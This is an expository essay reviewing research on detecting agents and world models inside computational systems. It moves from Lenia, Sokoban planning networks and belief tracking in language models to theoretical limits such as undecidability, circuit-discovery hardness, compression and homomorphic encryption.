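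Stricter definitions would exclude the forager. *A Matter of Time* (2026) traces the most basic kind of goal to a system that has to keep itself in existence, and reserves full agency for systems that also adjust what they do in light of things that haven't happened yet. The forager meets neither condition, because it can't starve and doesn't anticipate anything. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale for how stable an AI system's goals are, and the forager would be at the lowest level, which is purely reactive behaviour.

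### Agent-like behaviour and agent-like structure

Apart from Biehl and Virgo's definition, these tests mostly concern what a system does, or would do, rather than how it works inside. People often imagine that an agent also contains a model of the world and a separate process that searches the model for a good plan. The *agent-like structure problem* is the question of whether agent-like behaviour implies this design.

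A system can behave as if it plans without planning. Suppose a second forager considers every possible route and picks the shortest. A look-up table with 64 rows, one for each pair of positions, would give the same moves, and no experiment on the food could tell the two apart. A result like Virgo and colleagues' theorem about regulators doesn't distinguish them either, because it shows that an observer can interpret a successful system as having a model, not that the system has a separate part that is one.

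But tables grow very fast. If a forager received ten yes-or-no signals at each tick and took the last ten ticks into account, its table would need $2^{100}$ rows, about $10^{30}$, while a planning program could fit in a few pages. The more interesting version of the claim is therefore that if a system of limited size reliably steers distant parts of the world into a narrow range of outcomes, despite all kinds of disturbance, it almost certainly contains a world model and a search process. Nobody has proved this or shown that every similar claim is false.

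The word "reliably" excludes some easy counterexamples. A virus can make people all over the world cough without a model or a plan, but only until they develop immunity or a vaccine, and it can't respond to those unless it evolves. A thermostat keeps a room warm in ordinary weather, but not against a group of people determined to cool it. To keep the room warm despite them, it would have to cope with tactics its designers never considered, and it is hard to see how it could do that without something like a model.

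Evolution is a harder case because a species can spread and adapt to a wide range of conditions over many generations, but it isn't clear where its world model would be. Perhaps the information is in the genes and the search consists of reproduction and death, but then the system is the whole population over thousands of years. The table is similar, since something must have worked out what to put in its $10^{30}$ rows. As with the thermostat and its designers, the modelling and planning may have happened in the process that produced the table and left no separate trace inside it.

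A system may also model the world and plan without keeping the two apart. For example, a program could start with a rough plan, invent a few possible versions of the world, and adjust them to fit its observations. It could then improve the plan a little against these versions, throw them away, and repeat the process thousands of times. The program could end up with as good a plan as one that builds a single careful model and then searches it, though it would probably need more computation. But its memory would never contain a lasting picture of the world, so an investigator who looked for one would find nothing. Planning well may take the least computation when the model is kept separate, in which case systems under pressure to save computation would tend to have a separate model.

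Behavioural experiments can still show how much information about the world a system's choices carry. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) gives a procedure for agents that choose optimally under a range of changed conditions. The experimenter mixes two versions of the world in different proportions and finds the proportion at which the agent switches from one decision to another. This switching point depends on the probabilities that govern the world, so the experimenter can calculate those probabilities without examining the agent's internals. A large enough look-up table would switch at the same points, so the experimenter would calculate the same probabilities from it.

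## What evidence is there of agents with their own world models inside running systems?

Behaviour alone can't always distinguish a planner from a look-up table, so researchers have learned more from systems they could inspect, edit and restart. In the cases below, they knew what to look for because they had built the world themselves or had a full description of it.

### Patterns that survive in Lenia

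Lenia is a continuous version of the Game of Life. Each cell holds a value between 0 and 1. At every step, each cell takes a weighted sum of the values around it, and a growth function uses this sum to raise or lower the cell's value. Some rules produce soft-edged blobs that glide across the grid. To keep gliding, a blob has to grow at the front as fast as it dies at the back. This balance is easily upset, and the blobs that people had found by hand often fell apart when they hit something.

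Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search*, searched for rules that produce sturdier blobs. They added fixed obstacles that destroy any matter entering them. A blob has no sensors, so an obstacle can affect it only by damaging its edge. The search had to choose 132 numbers for the rule, as well as a starting pattern, and it repeated these steps:

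1. Pick a target position, usually a little further away than any blob has reached so far.
2. Take the stored rule whose blob came closest to that target.
3. Run it for 50 ticks with obstacles scattered over the far half of the grid, measure how much the result differs from a disc at the target, and adjust the numbers to reduce the difference. Do this many times, moving the obstacles each time.
4. Test the new rule with 20 more layouts of obstacles, and store it with the position its blob reached.

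The early targets were close, so the search first found blobs that held together and moved, then faster ones, and then ones that could get past obstacles.

A blob counted as moving if it travelled a minimum distance and stayed in one piece, without vanishing or spreading, long after the 50 ticks of training. Hamon and colleagues ran each moving blob 50 times for 2,000 ticks among 24 obstacles, one directly in its path, and called it a sensorimotor agent if it survived more than 95 percent of the runs. Ten searches produced 1,600 rules, of which 486 gave moving blobs, and 261 of those passed the obstacle test. With the same amount of computing, random search tried 117,000 rules and found 30 moving blobs, of which 20 passed.

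The ten best blobs then went through 45 harder tests, covering nine kinds of disturbance at five strengths each. They nearly always survived among 48 obstacles and when cells updated at random moments instead of all together. Fast-moving obstacles and strong noise could destroy them. When several blobs shared a grid, some kept apart, some travelled together, and some pairs collided and produced a third blob.

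These results are good evidence that a simple local rule can support things that recover from kinds of damage the search never used. They are weaker evidence of agency, because a blob only had to still be a single blob at the end to pass the obstacle test. When the researchers erased part of a blob by hand, it changed direction as it regrew, so damage alone may explain why blobs turn at obstacles. Hamon and colleagues acknowledge that some of their analysis is subjective, and they don't claim that the blobs have world models. To find one, they would need a task in which a blob has to prepare for an obstacle before touching it, and they suggest something like this for future work.

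Adding a movable disc made the blobs more like the ring box's forager. The researchers searched for a way for the disc to influence nearby cells so that blobs would follow it. They found one, and could then lead a blob around the grid by moving the disc. "It heads for the disc" is a good prediction of where such a blob goes, but the researchers had chosen the influence to produce that behavior.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

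Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. When a neural network plays, the game program holds the simulated world and the network controls the player. The question is whether the network also contains anything like that world.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a *model-free* network, meaning one with no built-in part for predicting the game. It learned from rewards over 250 million moves. The network has three layers, each with a memory of 32 grids the size of the board, and it updates all the grids three times before every move.

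The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which the next box will leave it. Both depend on what the network is going to do, so nobody can read them directly from the board. Probes that received only the 32 numbers the network stores for a square did far better than probes that received the board itself. When the researchers made the player stand still for five moves at the start, which gave the network 15 extra updates, the decoded plan became steadily more accurate.

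They then tried to change the plan. They designed levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" at the squares on the short route, and its vector for the direction of the long route at the start of that route. The player took the long route in 90 to 99 percent of levels, depending on which layer they edited, compared with 28 to 34 percent when they used random vectors of similar size. In other levels, they got the player to push a box the longer way round in 56 to 81 percent of cases, compared with 4 to 32 percent with random vectors.

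Earlier evidence of planning in such networks came from their behaviour. For example, this design solves more puzzles when it has extra time. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues found signs of look-ahead inside a chess-playing network, but according to Bush and colleagues, Jenner's team did not study whether the network could plan more generally.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how a network of the same design builds its plan. They didn't need probes, because single grids in the memory hold parts of the plan. In a "right" grid, for instance, a high value at a square means that the network will have a box on that square pushed to the right. Suppose a box is two squares above and two squares to the left of its target, with open floor between them:

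1. Filters that respond to the picture of the board mark a few squares near the box and near the target.
2. Another filter copies each mark in the "right" grid one square further right, which is where a box pushed right would land. A matching filter copies marks to the left, so the path also grows backwards from the target.
3. Weaker filters copy marks between the "right" and "down" grids, so that a path can turn a corner. Because they are weaker, paths tend to go straight on when they can.
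4. Walls and targets add negative values, which stop a path from running through them.
5. If a path leads to a dead end, the filters carry the negative values back along it and erase it, and another path can take its place.
6. Right-then-down and down-then-right are equally long here, so both paths appear. At the box's square, the marks for "right" and "down" suppress each other until only the stronger is left.
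7. A further set of grids picks out the direction at the player's own square, and this becomes the next move.

When the researchers removed the filters that connect the competing directions, both paths stayed active. When they strengthened the filters in steps 2 and 3 by a factor of 1.4, a network trained on ten-by-ten boards solved a 40-by-40 level. They also tested which grids store the plan by erasing what each one carried over from the previous step. Doing this to the 59 grids they had identified as holding paths lowered the solve rate by 57.6 percent. Doing it to the other 37 grids lowered the rate by 10.5 percent, while doing it to 37 path grids chosen at random lowered it by 41.3 percent.

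Steps 2 and 4 contain part of Sokoban's transition rule, namely that a pushed box moves one square and cannot enter a wall. Taufeeque and colleagues don't claim to have found the whole rule. The filters that predict where a box would go also build the plan, so an investigator would not find the world model in one place and the search process in another.

Although training penalised every move, the network marks long paths as strongly as short ones. It prefers short routes because their marks connect the box to the target sooner. The researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two routes.

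These networks are unusually easy to interpret because their memory has the same layout as the board and they apply the same filters at every square. Even so, 21 of the 96 grids have no known meaning. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main parts in four other networks that they trained. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a version of Pac-Man and in a network of a different design, but they do not settle whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in any ordinary environment.

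### Where a language model keeps a character's beliefs

A language model may have to keep track of several people who know different things. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Both containers are opaque, and neither person can see what the other is doing. Carla believes the cup contains coffee, while Bob doesn't know what is in it.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) investigates how Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers questions about such stories. The researchers proposed an algorithm, then tested it by copying activity from one run of the model into another, using 80 examples that the model answered correctly. In their algorithm, the model labels each character, container and drink as first or second. At the word "coffee", it stores the labels for Carla and the cup next to the label for the drink. When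 a question mentions Carla and the cup, the model finds where their two labels occur together and retrieves the label "second drink", which it then uses to retrieve the word "coffee". The researchers call each retrieval a *lookback*.

One experiment tests whether the model's activity contains the answer itself or only a label for it. In a second story, Carla fills her cup with tea before Bob fills his bottle, so the right answer about Carla is the first drink. The researchers copied the activity at the very end of the second prompt into the run on the first story. If this activity contains the answer itself, the model should output "tea". If it contains only the label "first drink", the model should output "beer", which is the first drink in the first story but the wrong answer to both. Copying from layers 34 to 52 produced "beer", while copying from layers after 56 produced "tea". The network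 therefore replaces the label with the word somewhere between layers 52 and 56.

Further swaps showed that the labels for the character and container reach the word for the drink in layers 33 to 38. So the network stores a record at the word "coffee" that links the drink to Carla and her cup, and it finds this record when a question needs it. It doesn't seem to keep a separate store of her beliefs.

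If the story states that Bob can see what Carla does, the network also creates a label for that sentence in layers 10 to 23. By layer 31 the effect has reached the question, and the network can answer "coffee" for Bob as well. In the layers between, copying the activity at either the sentence or the question alone didn't change the answer, but copying both did. This suggests that the network has to match two copies of the label. Prakash and colleagues couldn't establish exactly what the network then retrieves, because stories with two characters leave several possibilities open. They found similar mechanisms in two other language models and with an existing set of stories by other researchers.

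The experiments show convincingly where the network stores this information, but it's less clear that the information should be called a "belief". In the main stories, each container is filled only once, by one character, so some characters don't know what a container holds, but none has a false belief about it. A network that only tracked who had handled what, and who had been watching, would give the same answers.

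### Are the characters agents?

In a 2022 essay called *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer Janus argued that we should think of a language model as a simulator of characters rather than as a character itself. The model learns to continue text, most of which was written by people with beliefs and goals. Tracking what a person knows and wants helps the model predict what they would write next. On this view, the network is like the laws of physics, and the characters are like things that happen under those laws. One network can simulate both sides of an argument, so neither side's goals have to be the network's own.

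There are good reasons to be cautious about calling the characters agents. The record at the word "coffee" could be just a note that the network uses to answer questions about Carla, much as a novelist might keep a page headed "What Carla knows" without Carla existing. In the experiments, the characters never acted on what they believed. And when a character in a longer story does act sensibly, the network may only be reproducing how such stories usually go.

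An experiment could test this by changing what a character believes and letting the story continue. The belief and the facts would have to differ in the story, because in the stories above the network apparently uses one record of the coffee for both. Suppose Carla wants coffee, but someone replaced the coffee in her cup with tea while she was out of the room. Researchers could edit the network's activity so that Carla knows about the swap, without changing the text. If she then pours the tea away and makes fresh coffee, while Bob goes on as before, her belief affects what she does in the story and not only how the network answers questions about what she believes.

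They could also change the story's world so that the usual action no longer works, for example by locking the cupboard where Carla keeps the coffee. If her goal explains what happens next, she should look for the key or borrow coffee from a neighbour, even in situations unlike those in familiar stories. A character who passed both tests would be an agent in the modest sense that her goals and information predict what she does. Passing them wouldn't show that she feels anything, and Prakash and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence of sentience.

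### Extracting a model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct the probabilities that govern its world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that an agent can behave intelligently by reacting to the world without representing it, because the world is its own best model. The proof shows that this can't work for every kind of competence.

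The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The world has finitely many states and at least two possible actions. Every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities never change.
- The agent sees the whole state, accepts goals as instructions, and doesn't choose at random.
- A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, such as being in a certain place and then moving to another, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

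The ring box's forager accepts no instructions, so imagine one that does. It lives on an icy ring, where a clockwise step from cell 2 reaches cell 3 with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves the forager where it was. The investigator doesn't know this number. She starts the forager at cell 5 and tells it to achieve *either* of these goals:

- Begin with a clockwise step. Later, try the step from cell 2 ten times and reach cell 3 *at most* $k$ times.
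- Begin with an anticlockwise step. Later, try the step from cell 2 ten times and reach cell 3 *more than* $k$ times.

The forager's first step reveals which goal it is pursuing, so the investigator doesn't have to watch the rest. She repeats the question for different values of $k$:

| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ | Chance of more than $k$ | Best first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Anticlockwise |
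| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Anticlockwise |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Clockwise |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Clockwise |

A perfect forager switches at $k=7$, so she estimates the probability as 7/10. This estimate is exactly right partly by luck, because the forager would switch at 7 for any probability between about 0.645 and 0.74. She can then do the same for every other state, action and result.

If $p$ is the true probability and $\hat p$ the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

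$$|\hat p-p|\le\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

A goal with ten tries has 21 sub-goals, one for the first step and two for each try. With $n=21$ and $\delta=0$, the error is at most 0.14. If the forager is only guaranteed to succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent, it may switch anywhere from 6 to 8, and the limit on the error rises to 0.20. Using about four times as many tries halves the limit, so even a mediocre agent reveals a lot if it can handle very long goals.

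An agent that pursues only immediate goals doesn't need a world model. It has to know which action is most likely to reach a state on the next step, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent's choices give no information about the probabilities.

The researchers also tried the method on agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. With the longest goals, the average error was 0.155 for agents that had learned from 500 steps of experience and 0.031 for those that had learned from 10,000. All of the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't cover them, but the method still worked. The researchers had given these agents explicit world models. The extraction procedure didn't use those models, so the experiment is a fair test of the procedure, but it doesn't show that an agent without a built-in model would acquire one.

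### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies whatever the agent looks like inside, so even an enormous look-up table would satisfy it. Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. This is a looser sense of "world model" than a board that a probe can find inside a network. But *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) also accepts that one can view any policy for choosing actions as implicitly containing a model.

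A more practical difficulty with an opaque object is that the investigator has to give the agent instructions. She would need to find out how it receives goals, if it does, and then express her questions in terms of the world's states. By then she would already have done much of the work of recovering the world.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the assumptions. The agent may choose at random, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. If $\delta$ were one half or more, the agent could toss a coin between the two goals every time, which would always give at least half the best possible chance of success and reveal nothing.

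The theorem also holds when the agent sees only part of the state, or none of it, which Cifuentes calls counterintuitive. Because there is no time limit, an agent that wanders at random will eventually make its ten tries, even if it doesn't know when it has made them. It only has to make the right choice at the start, and for that it needs to know the probability. The goals must be stated in terms of the world's real states, because an agent could perfectly achieve goals that concerned only its observations without knowing the world. Cifuentes suggests that a penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

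Cifuentes also proved that much simpler questions are enough. The investigator can ask the icy forager to choose between failing on its first try and succeeding $r$ times in a row. The chance of failing is 0.3, while the chance of three successes in a row is $0.7^3=0.343$ and of four is $0.7^4=0.240$. A perfect forager therefore prefers three successes to a failure, but a failure to four successes. From these two choices, she can work out that the chance of success is between 0.68 and 0.72. With questions like these, the error shrinks roughly as $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$.

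### Whose model is it?

The investigator infers these probabilities from the agent's choices, so her estimates can be wrong about the world. If the forager believes that the icy step succeeds only half the time, it will switch at $k=5$, and she will estimate 0.5 however slippery the ice really is. The theorem still holds, because this forager isn't very competent. At $k=5$ it picks a goal with a 15 percent chance of success when it could have picked one with an 85 percent chance.

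Richens and colleagues set out to show that competent agents must learn the true probabilities, but they point out that the same procedure recovers an agent's beliefs if its choices are nearly optimal according to its own model. In their experiment, making the goals 60 times as long reduced the error only from 0.171 to 0.155 for agents with only 500 steps of experience. Longer goals gave a more precise picture of what these agents had learned, and most of the remaining error was probably in the agents' own models.

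The recovered model also leaves out much of the world that contains the agent. It covers only the states the investigator used to express the goals, so she could never learn about the wires underneath from the forager's choices. It may leave out causes too. If two things change in the same step, an agent can achieve every goal without knowing which of them affects the other.

If the investigator has recovered the world's rule separately, she can compare it with the agent's model. If attempts to cross the ice succeed 70 percent of the time, but the forager chooses as if they succeed only 50 percent of the time, she can predict that it will take detours around the ice that aren't worth the extra steps.

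## What could make a simulated world impossible to find?

An investigator could apply every method described so far correctly and still miss a simulated world. It is mathematically impossible for any test to work on all programs, and a test that works in principle may take longer than anyone can wait. The program may store its world so compactly that no part of memory resembles it, or its makers may have encrypted it. An investigator has a much better chance against some of these four obstacles than others, though people often treat them as one problem.

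### No test works on every program

In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given property of behaviour, such as "outputs the square of its input". This result, *Rice's theorem*, applies to any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it.

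A similar proof works for simulating an agent, which isn't quite a property of this kind because it depends on what happens inside a program as well as on the output. A program could search for positive whole numbers that solve an equation, trying them one after another, and start running the ring box's world if it finds a solution. With the equation $x^2-61y^2=1$, the forager first appears when $y$ reaches 226,153,980. With an equation that has no solution, it never appears. Anyone with a general test for simulated foragers could therefore find out which equations have solutions, but Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof in 1970 that no procedure can do this for every equation. The argument works for any definition of an agent that a simulated creature can satisfy and a plain search through numbers can't.

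If a program simulates a forager, someone who runs it and can recognise one will eventually see it, but if there is no forager, she may wait forever without finding that out.

None of this prevents success on a particular machine. People have proved that many individual equations have no solution, and each such proof would show that the matching program never simulates anything. The general result also depends on unlimited memory. A device with $n$ bits, a fixed rule and no inputs has only $2^n$ states, so it must repeat one within $2^n$ ticks, and after that it does nothing new. A complete check is easy for the ring box. It is possible in principle for the Atari console's memory, but nobody could finish it. Every real device is finite, so in practice the obstacle is the amount of computation a complete check takes.

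### The cost of an exact answer

How fast the amount of computation needed grows depends on the question. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) worked this out for simple layered neural networks, assuming that the investigator can see every connection. They define a *circuit* as a subset of the network's neurons. A circuit is *sufficient* for an input if it still gives the network's output when every other neuron is removed. There are about $2.6\times10^{23}$ ways to choose ten neurons from a network of 1,000, so finding a sufficient circuit of that size requires a method that avoids checking them all.

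Probably no such method works for every network. The problem is *NP-complete*, which means that anyone can check a proposed answer quickly, but a quick method for finding answers would also quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a quick method. ("Quickly" means in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.) The table gives their results for several questions.

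| Question | For given inputs | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most $u$ neurons? | NP-complete | Harder still, because even checking an answer is hard |
| Can removing at most $u$ neurons change the output? | NP-complete | At least as hard |
| Can copying the activity of at most $k$ neurons from another run reproduce that run's output? | NP-complete | At least as hard |
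| Does the output survive the removal of any $k$ neurons from a chosen group? | Hard, but manageable if the group is small | Manageable if the network also has few inputs |
| Which neurons respond to one set of inputs and not to another? | Quick | Not settled |
| Which circuit is sufficient and contains a neuron it can't do without? | Quick | Not settled |

The hard questions stay hard even for networks with few layers. Settling for a circuit close to the smallest doesn't help either.

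The last question is easy because an investigator can delete neurons one at a time until the output changes. The circuit just before that change is sufficient, and it stops being sufficient without the neuron she deleted last. With 1,000 neurons, this takes at most 1,000 runs, but the circuit may still contain many neurons that do nothing useful. Adolfi and colleagues call such a circuit *quasi-minimal*. They suggest that a popular automated tool, which also removes one part at a time, often solves this easier problem instead of the intended one. That would explain why its circuits can include unnecessary parts and can fail on inputs outside the tests.

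These results concern the networks that are hardest to analyze, and trained networks might be easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests they are not, since existing tools often disagree. But someone looking for a world seldom needs the smallest circuit. The researchers who traced plans through the Sokoban network identified 59 grids that held paths, and their explanation would still hold if 50 were enough. Programs for solving NP-complete problems also often do well in practice. The amount of computation needed is a more serious obstacle to negative claims, such as that a network contains no world besides the one somebody has found.

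### Worlds that nobody writes out cell by cell

A program can also simulate a world without ever storing a picture of it. The standard example uses the Game of Life, in which every cell of a grid is alive or dead. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three becomes live, and every other cell is dead at the next step. An ordinary program stores the grid and updates each cell in turn. In the early 1980s Bill Gosper described a faster method called *Hashlife*:

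1. The program divides the grid into squares, each made of four smaller squares, down to single cells.
2. It stores each distinct square once, however often it occurs. An empty region of 1,024 by 1,024 cells needs only 11 records, one for each size of empty square.
3. With each square, it stores what the centre will become. Influence travels at most one cell per step, so a square 1,024 cells wide completely determines its central 512 by 512 cells 256 steps later. The program works this out once from smaller squares, and looks it up whenever the same square occurs again.

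Someone who examined the memory might find no complete grid for any single moment. John Regehr explains in his essay *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?* that two cells $n$ cells apart may be up to $n$ steps apart in time, so a probe for "the cell at this place now" would have no clear target. Editing would be confusing too, because changing one shared record would change that pattern everywhere it occurs but would not update the futures already stored for larger squares that contain it. The program finds its records using a hash table, the structure that baffled Green.

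Hashlife still leaves traces. It saves work only if the world repeats itself, and it can be slower than an ordinary program on chaotic patterns. An investigator could notice that a few records are used almost everywhere and ask what they have in common.

It's less clear whether the skipped steps are part of the simulation. Regehr argues that beings in such a world couldn't notice the shortcut, because the world's rules haven't changed. But a program that jumped straight from the world's first moment to its last would differ from Hashlife only in degree, and it is hard to believe that anyone lived in between. He suspects that something is wrong with the whole idea of simulating self-aware beings. A reader of the essay proposed that a program simulated a creature's death if someone could retrieve the details of it, and didn't if it skipped to the end. This fits the definition of a simulated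 world as variables that a computation holds and advances. Under that definition, Hashlife simulates a pattern's movements when it first computes them, but it's doubtful that it simulates them again each time it looks up the result.

Efficient storage can also remove every visible regularity. Suppose a machine records weather that is sunny on half of all days, cloudy on a quarter, and rainy or snowy on an eighth each, with no connection between one day and the next. A simple code writes 00 for sunny, 01 for cloudy, 10 for rainy and 11 for snowy. Its first digit is 0 three-quarters of the time, which anyone might notice. A better code writes 0, 10, 110 and 111 instead. It averages 1.75 digits a day rather than 2, and its digits have exactly the same statistics as fair coin flips.

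Lachmann, Newman and Moore, in *The Physical Limits of Communication*, found a similar result for light. They asked how a sender with a fixed amount of energy could transmit the most information. In the best possible code, the average number of photons in a state of energy $\varepsilon$ is

$$\frac{1}{e^{\varepsilon/T}-1},$$

which is also the formula for the glow of an ideal hot object (a black body) at temperature $T$. A receiver without the code could not tell the message from heat. They describe this as a thought experiment, and it doesn't show how to build such a transmitter. *Interstellar communication. III. Optimal frequency to maximize data rate* (2017) adds that the result requires a path on which no light is lost. Almost no natural source is a perfect black body, so a perfect one might itself attract attention.

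People searching for alien signals have only the signal. According to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), they don't know how a sender might have encoded, compressed or encrypted it, or even whether it contains an image or a series of measurements. Someone who finds a working machine has an advantage. The machine must use its own records to advance its world, so whatever is needed to interpret them is somewhere inside, though encryption can take this advantage away.

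### A world advanced under encryption

With ordinary encryption, a computer has to decrypt data to work on it. With *homomorphic encryption*, the computer can work on the encrypted data without the key.

Suppose the makers of the ring box choose a secret number, 5, and add it (mod 8) to the positions of the forager and the food. A forager at 2 and food at 3 become 7 and 0. The world's rule depends only on the gap between them, so the box can still advance the world correctly without using the secret number. After three ticks, it holds 7 and 5. The makers subtract 5 from each and get 2 and 0, the positions of the forager and food after three ticks in the original run.

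This hides very little, since anyone can still see the gap close. *Fully homomorphic* encryption hides every value but still allows addition and multiplication, which are enough to build any calculation on bits. A mailing-list post called *Fully Homomorphic Encryption* describes a hypothetical brain simulation in which every addition and multiplication has been replaced by its encrypted counterpart. Its owner gives the encrypted brain state to someone else, who computes a year of the brain's activity and returns the result, still encrypted.

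The values look like noise to anyone without the key. If the encryption is as strong as people believe, which nobody has proved, they could not recover the values in any feasible time, even with a complete description of the computer's physical state. Trying keys one by one is hopeless, as with the combination lock, because a nearly correct key looks no better than any other wrong one.

The encryption protects the data but may leave the program visible. An investigator who saw which values the machine added and multiplied might work out the rule and learn that one thing was chasing another, but not where either was. If the program was part of the encrypted data, she would see only a general-purpose computer running.

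*Program obfuscation* rewrites a program so that it still works but nobody can understand it. Ideally, having the rewritten code would reveal no more than running it. Researchers proved that this is impossible in general, as *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) recounts, and proposed a weaker goal called *indistinguishability obfuscation*. If two programs have the same size and always give the same outputs, nobody can feasibly tell their obfuscated versions apart. For example, if two such programs print identical weather reports, one by simulating an atmosphere and the other by reading from a list, no feasible test of the obfuscated code could show which program it came from.

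A simple but extremely slow method achieves this for circuits. It lists every circuit of the given size that does the same job and always outputs the first in alphabetical order. The two weather programs would then become the same circuit, so there would no longer be a hidden fact about which one contains an atmosphere.

### Is the encrypted world really there?

Jessica Taylor (writing as jessicata, 2025) argues in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* that an encrypted mind is probably conscious even if nobody has the key. She develops a thought experiment she credits to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

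Taylor assumes that a computer running the right program, such as a brain simulation, can be conscious. Suppose a company encrypts its simulated workers but keeps the key beside the computer. It decrypts their output and finds that they have written papers about consciousness. Taylor thinks it would be odd to say that the encryption had removed their experience but left the papers. Someone then moves the key away a centimetre at a time until it is a light year from the computer. No single centimetre should determine whether the workers are conscious. Finally, someone destroys the key. Destroying it a light year away can't immediately affect the computer, so this shouldn't matter either.

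The encrypted mind would then know things, such as what it was looking at, that nobody could feasibly work out from all the physical facts. One explanation Taylor considers, and finds the least intuitive, is that some facts about minds can't be worked out efficiently from anything real. She favours the alternatives, which are that reality has more computing power than physics does, or that it contains higher-level information that physics leaves out. Either would mean that strict physicalism, the view that reality is nothing more than physics, is false.

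The commenter J Bostock finds the option Taylor likes least the most intuitive, and doesn't see why knowing a brain's physical state should make its contents easy to compute. This seems right, because physicalism requires only that the physical facts determine the mental ones, not that anyone can work them out quickly. A large number has definite prime factors even if nobody can find them. Taylor anticipates the comparison with mathematics and answers that the encrypted mind already has its knowledge and can check it, so the knowledge ought to exist somewhere in reality. But it could exist in the encrypted state, in a form that only the mind can use.

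Her argument for consciousness also depends heavily on its first assumption. Someone who is certain that a machine full of apparent noise can't be conscious could reverse the argument and conclude that the unencrypted program wasn't conscious either.

Another commenter, Adele Lopez, suggested leaving consciousness out and considering a simulated robot that senses its surroundings and draws simple conclusions from them. Many interpretation maps might fit the encrypted machine, but Lopez would favor the shorter ones. The encrypted robot does much better on this test than Putnam's rock, because a map from the rock to a robot has to list what each moment stands for, while the map for the encrypted machine is just a key and a decryption program. The encrypted machine's map also works for states the machine has never reached. So the robot's world is there by the ordinary definition of implementation,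 although nobody without the key could find it.

### Do things hide by accident?

Most objects that people want to understand were not designed to hide how they work. Encryption requires someone to choose a key, and each encrypted step takes far more computation than a plain one, so there is no obvious reason why training a network to perform well would lead it to encrypt anything. But Green found that a system can be unintelligible without anyone intending it. An optimist therefore needs some reason to think that people could describe the structure of a system even when nobody tried to hide it.

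The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed a principle that might provide one: if an outrageous coincidence seems to happen in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 3s turned out to make up 11 percent of the digits of π instead of 10 percent, mathematicians would expect an explanation. The ring box fits the principle. One parity of its wires flips at every tick because the box contains a counter. If the transition table were filled in at random, the chance that any parity would do this would be less than 1 in $10^{74}$.

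The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* presents a conjecture that the centre formulated in 2023 to make Gowers's idea precise. It concerns reversible circuits, which take in $3n$ bits and give out $3n$ bits without losing information. A circuit has property $P$ if no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output ending in $n$ zeros. There are $2^{2n}$ such inputs, and each has a chance of about $2^{-n}$ of producing such an output, so if the circuit behaved randomly, the chance of $P$ would be

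$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}}\approx e^{-2^n}.$$

With $n=10$, this is about 1 in $10^{445}$. But a circuit that flips every bit has the property, because it turns final zeros into ones.

According to the conjecture, there is a quick checking procedure that takes a circuit and a hint. It accepts any circuit with property $P$ if given the right hint, which is reasonably short, but rejects 99 percent of random circuits whatever the hint. The hint is supposed to point out the structure responsible for the property, though the conjecture doesn't require this. If the figure were 100 percent, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Most experts doubt that NP = coNP, since it would give every claim of this kind a short proof.

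Nobody has proved the conjecture, and the centre suspects that, if it is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can't settle it. Eric Neyman, a researcher there, reports that small circuits with property $P$ had very obvious structure in the centre's experiments, but small circuits have little room for obscure structure. Jacob Hilton has said that the centre would have to abandon the conjecture if more than a tiny fraction of random circuits had the property, because having it would no longer be an outrageous coincidence. The sceptical note *refuting NCP* accepts the principle for many compressible systems but not in general. Even that limited version could be useful, because a simulated world with a simple rule is a compressible system.

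The conjecture doesn't rule out encryption. An encrypted ring box also has a short explanation, but the explanation includes the key. A short hint can exist without anyone being able to find it. The centre acknowledges this problem in *Competing with sampling* (2025), and adds that an explanation of a neural network might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. Its explanations are meant for algorithms, which could use them, for example, to estimate how often a network will do something dangerous. An algorithm could do this without anybody learning that the network contained a forager.

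The centre proposes building explanations during training to make them easier to find. A second program would track the network during training and record each piece of structure as it formed, taking about as long as the training itself. This might work for people who train their own networks, but people who find a sealed box would have to start with the finished object.
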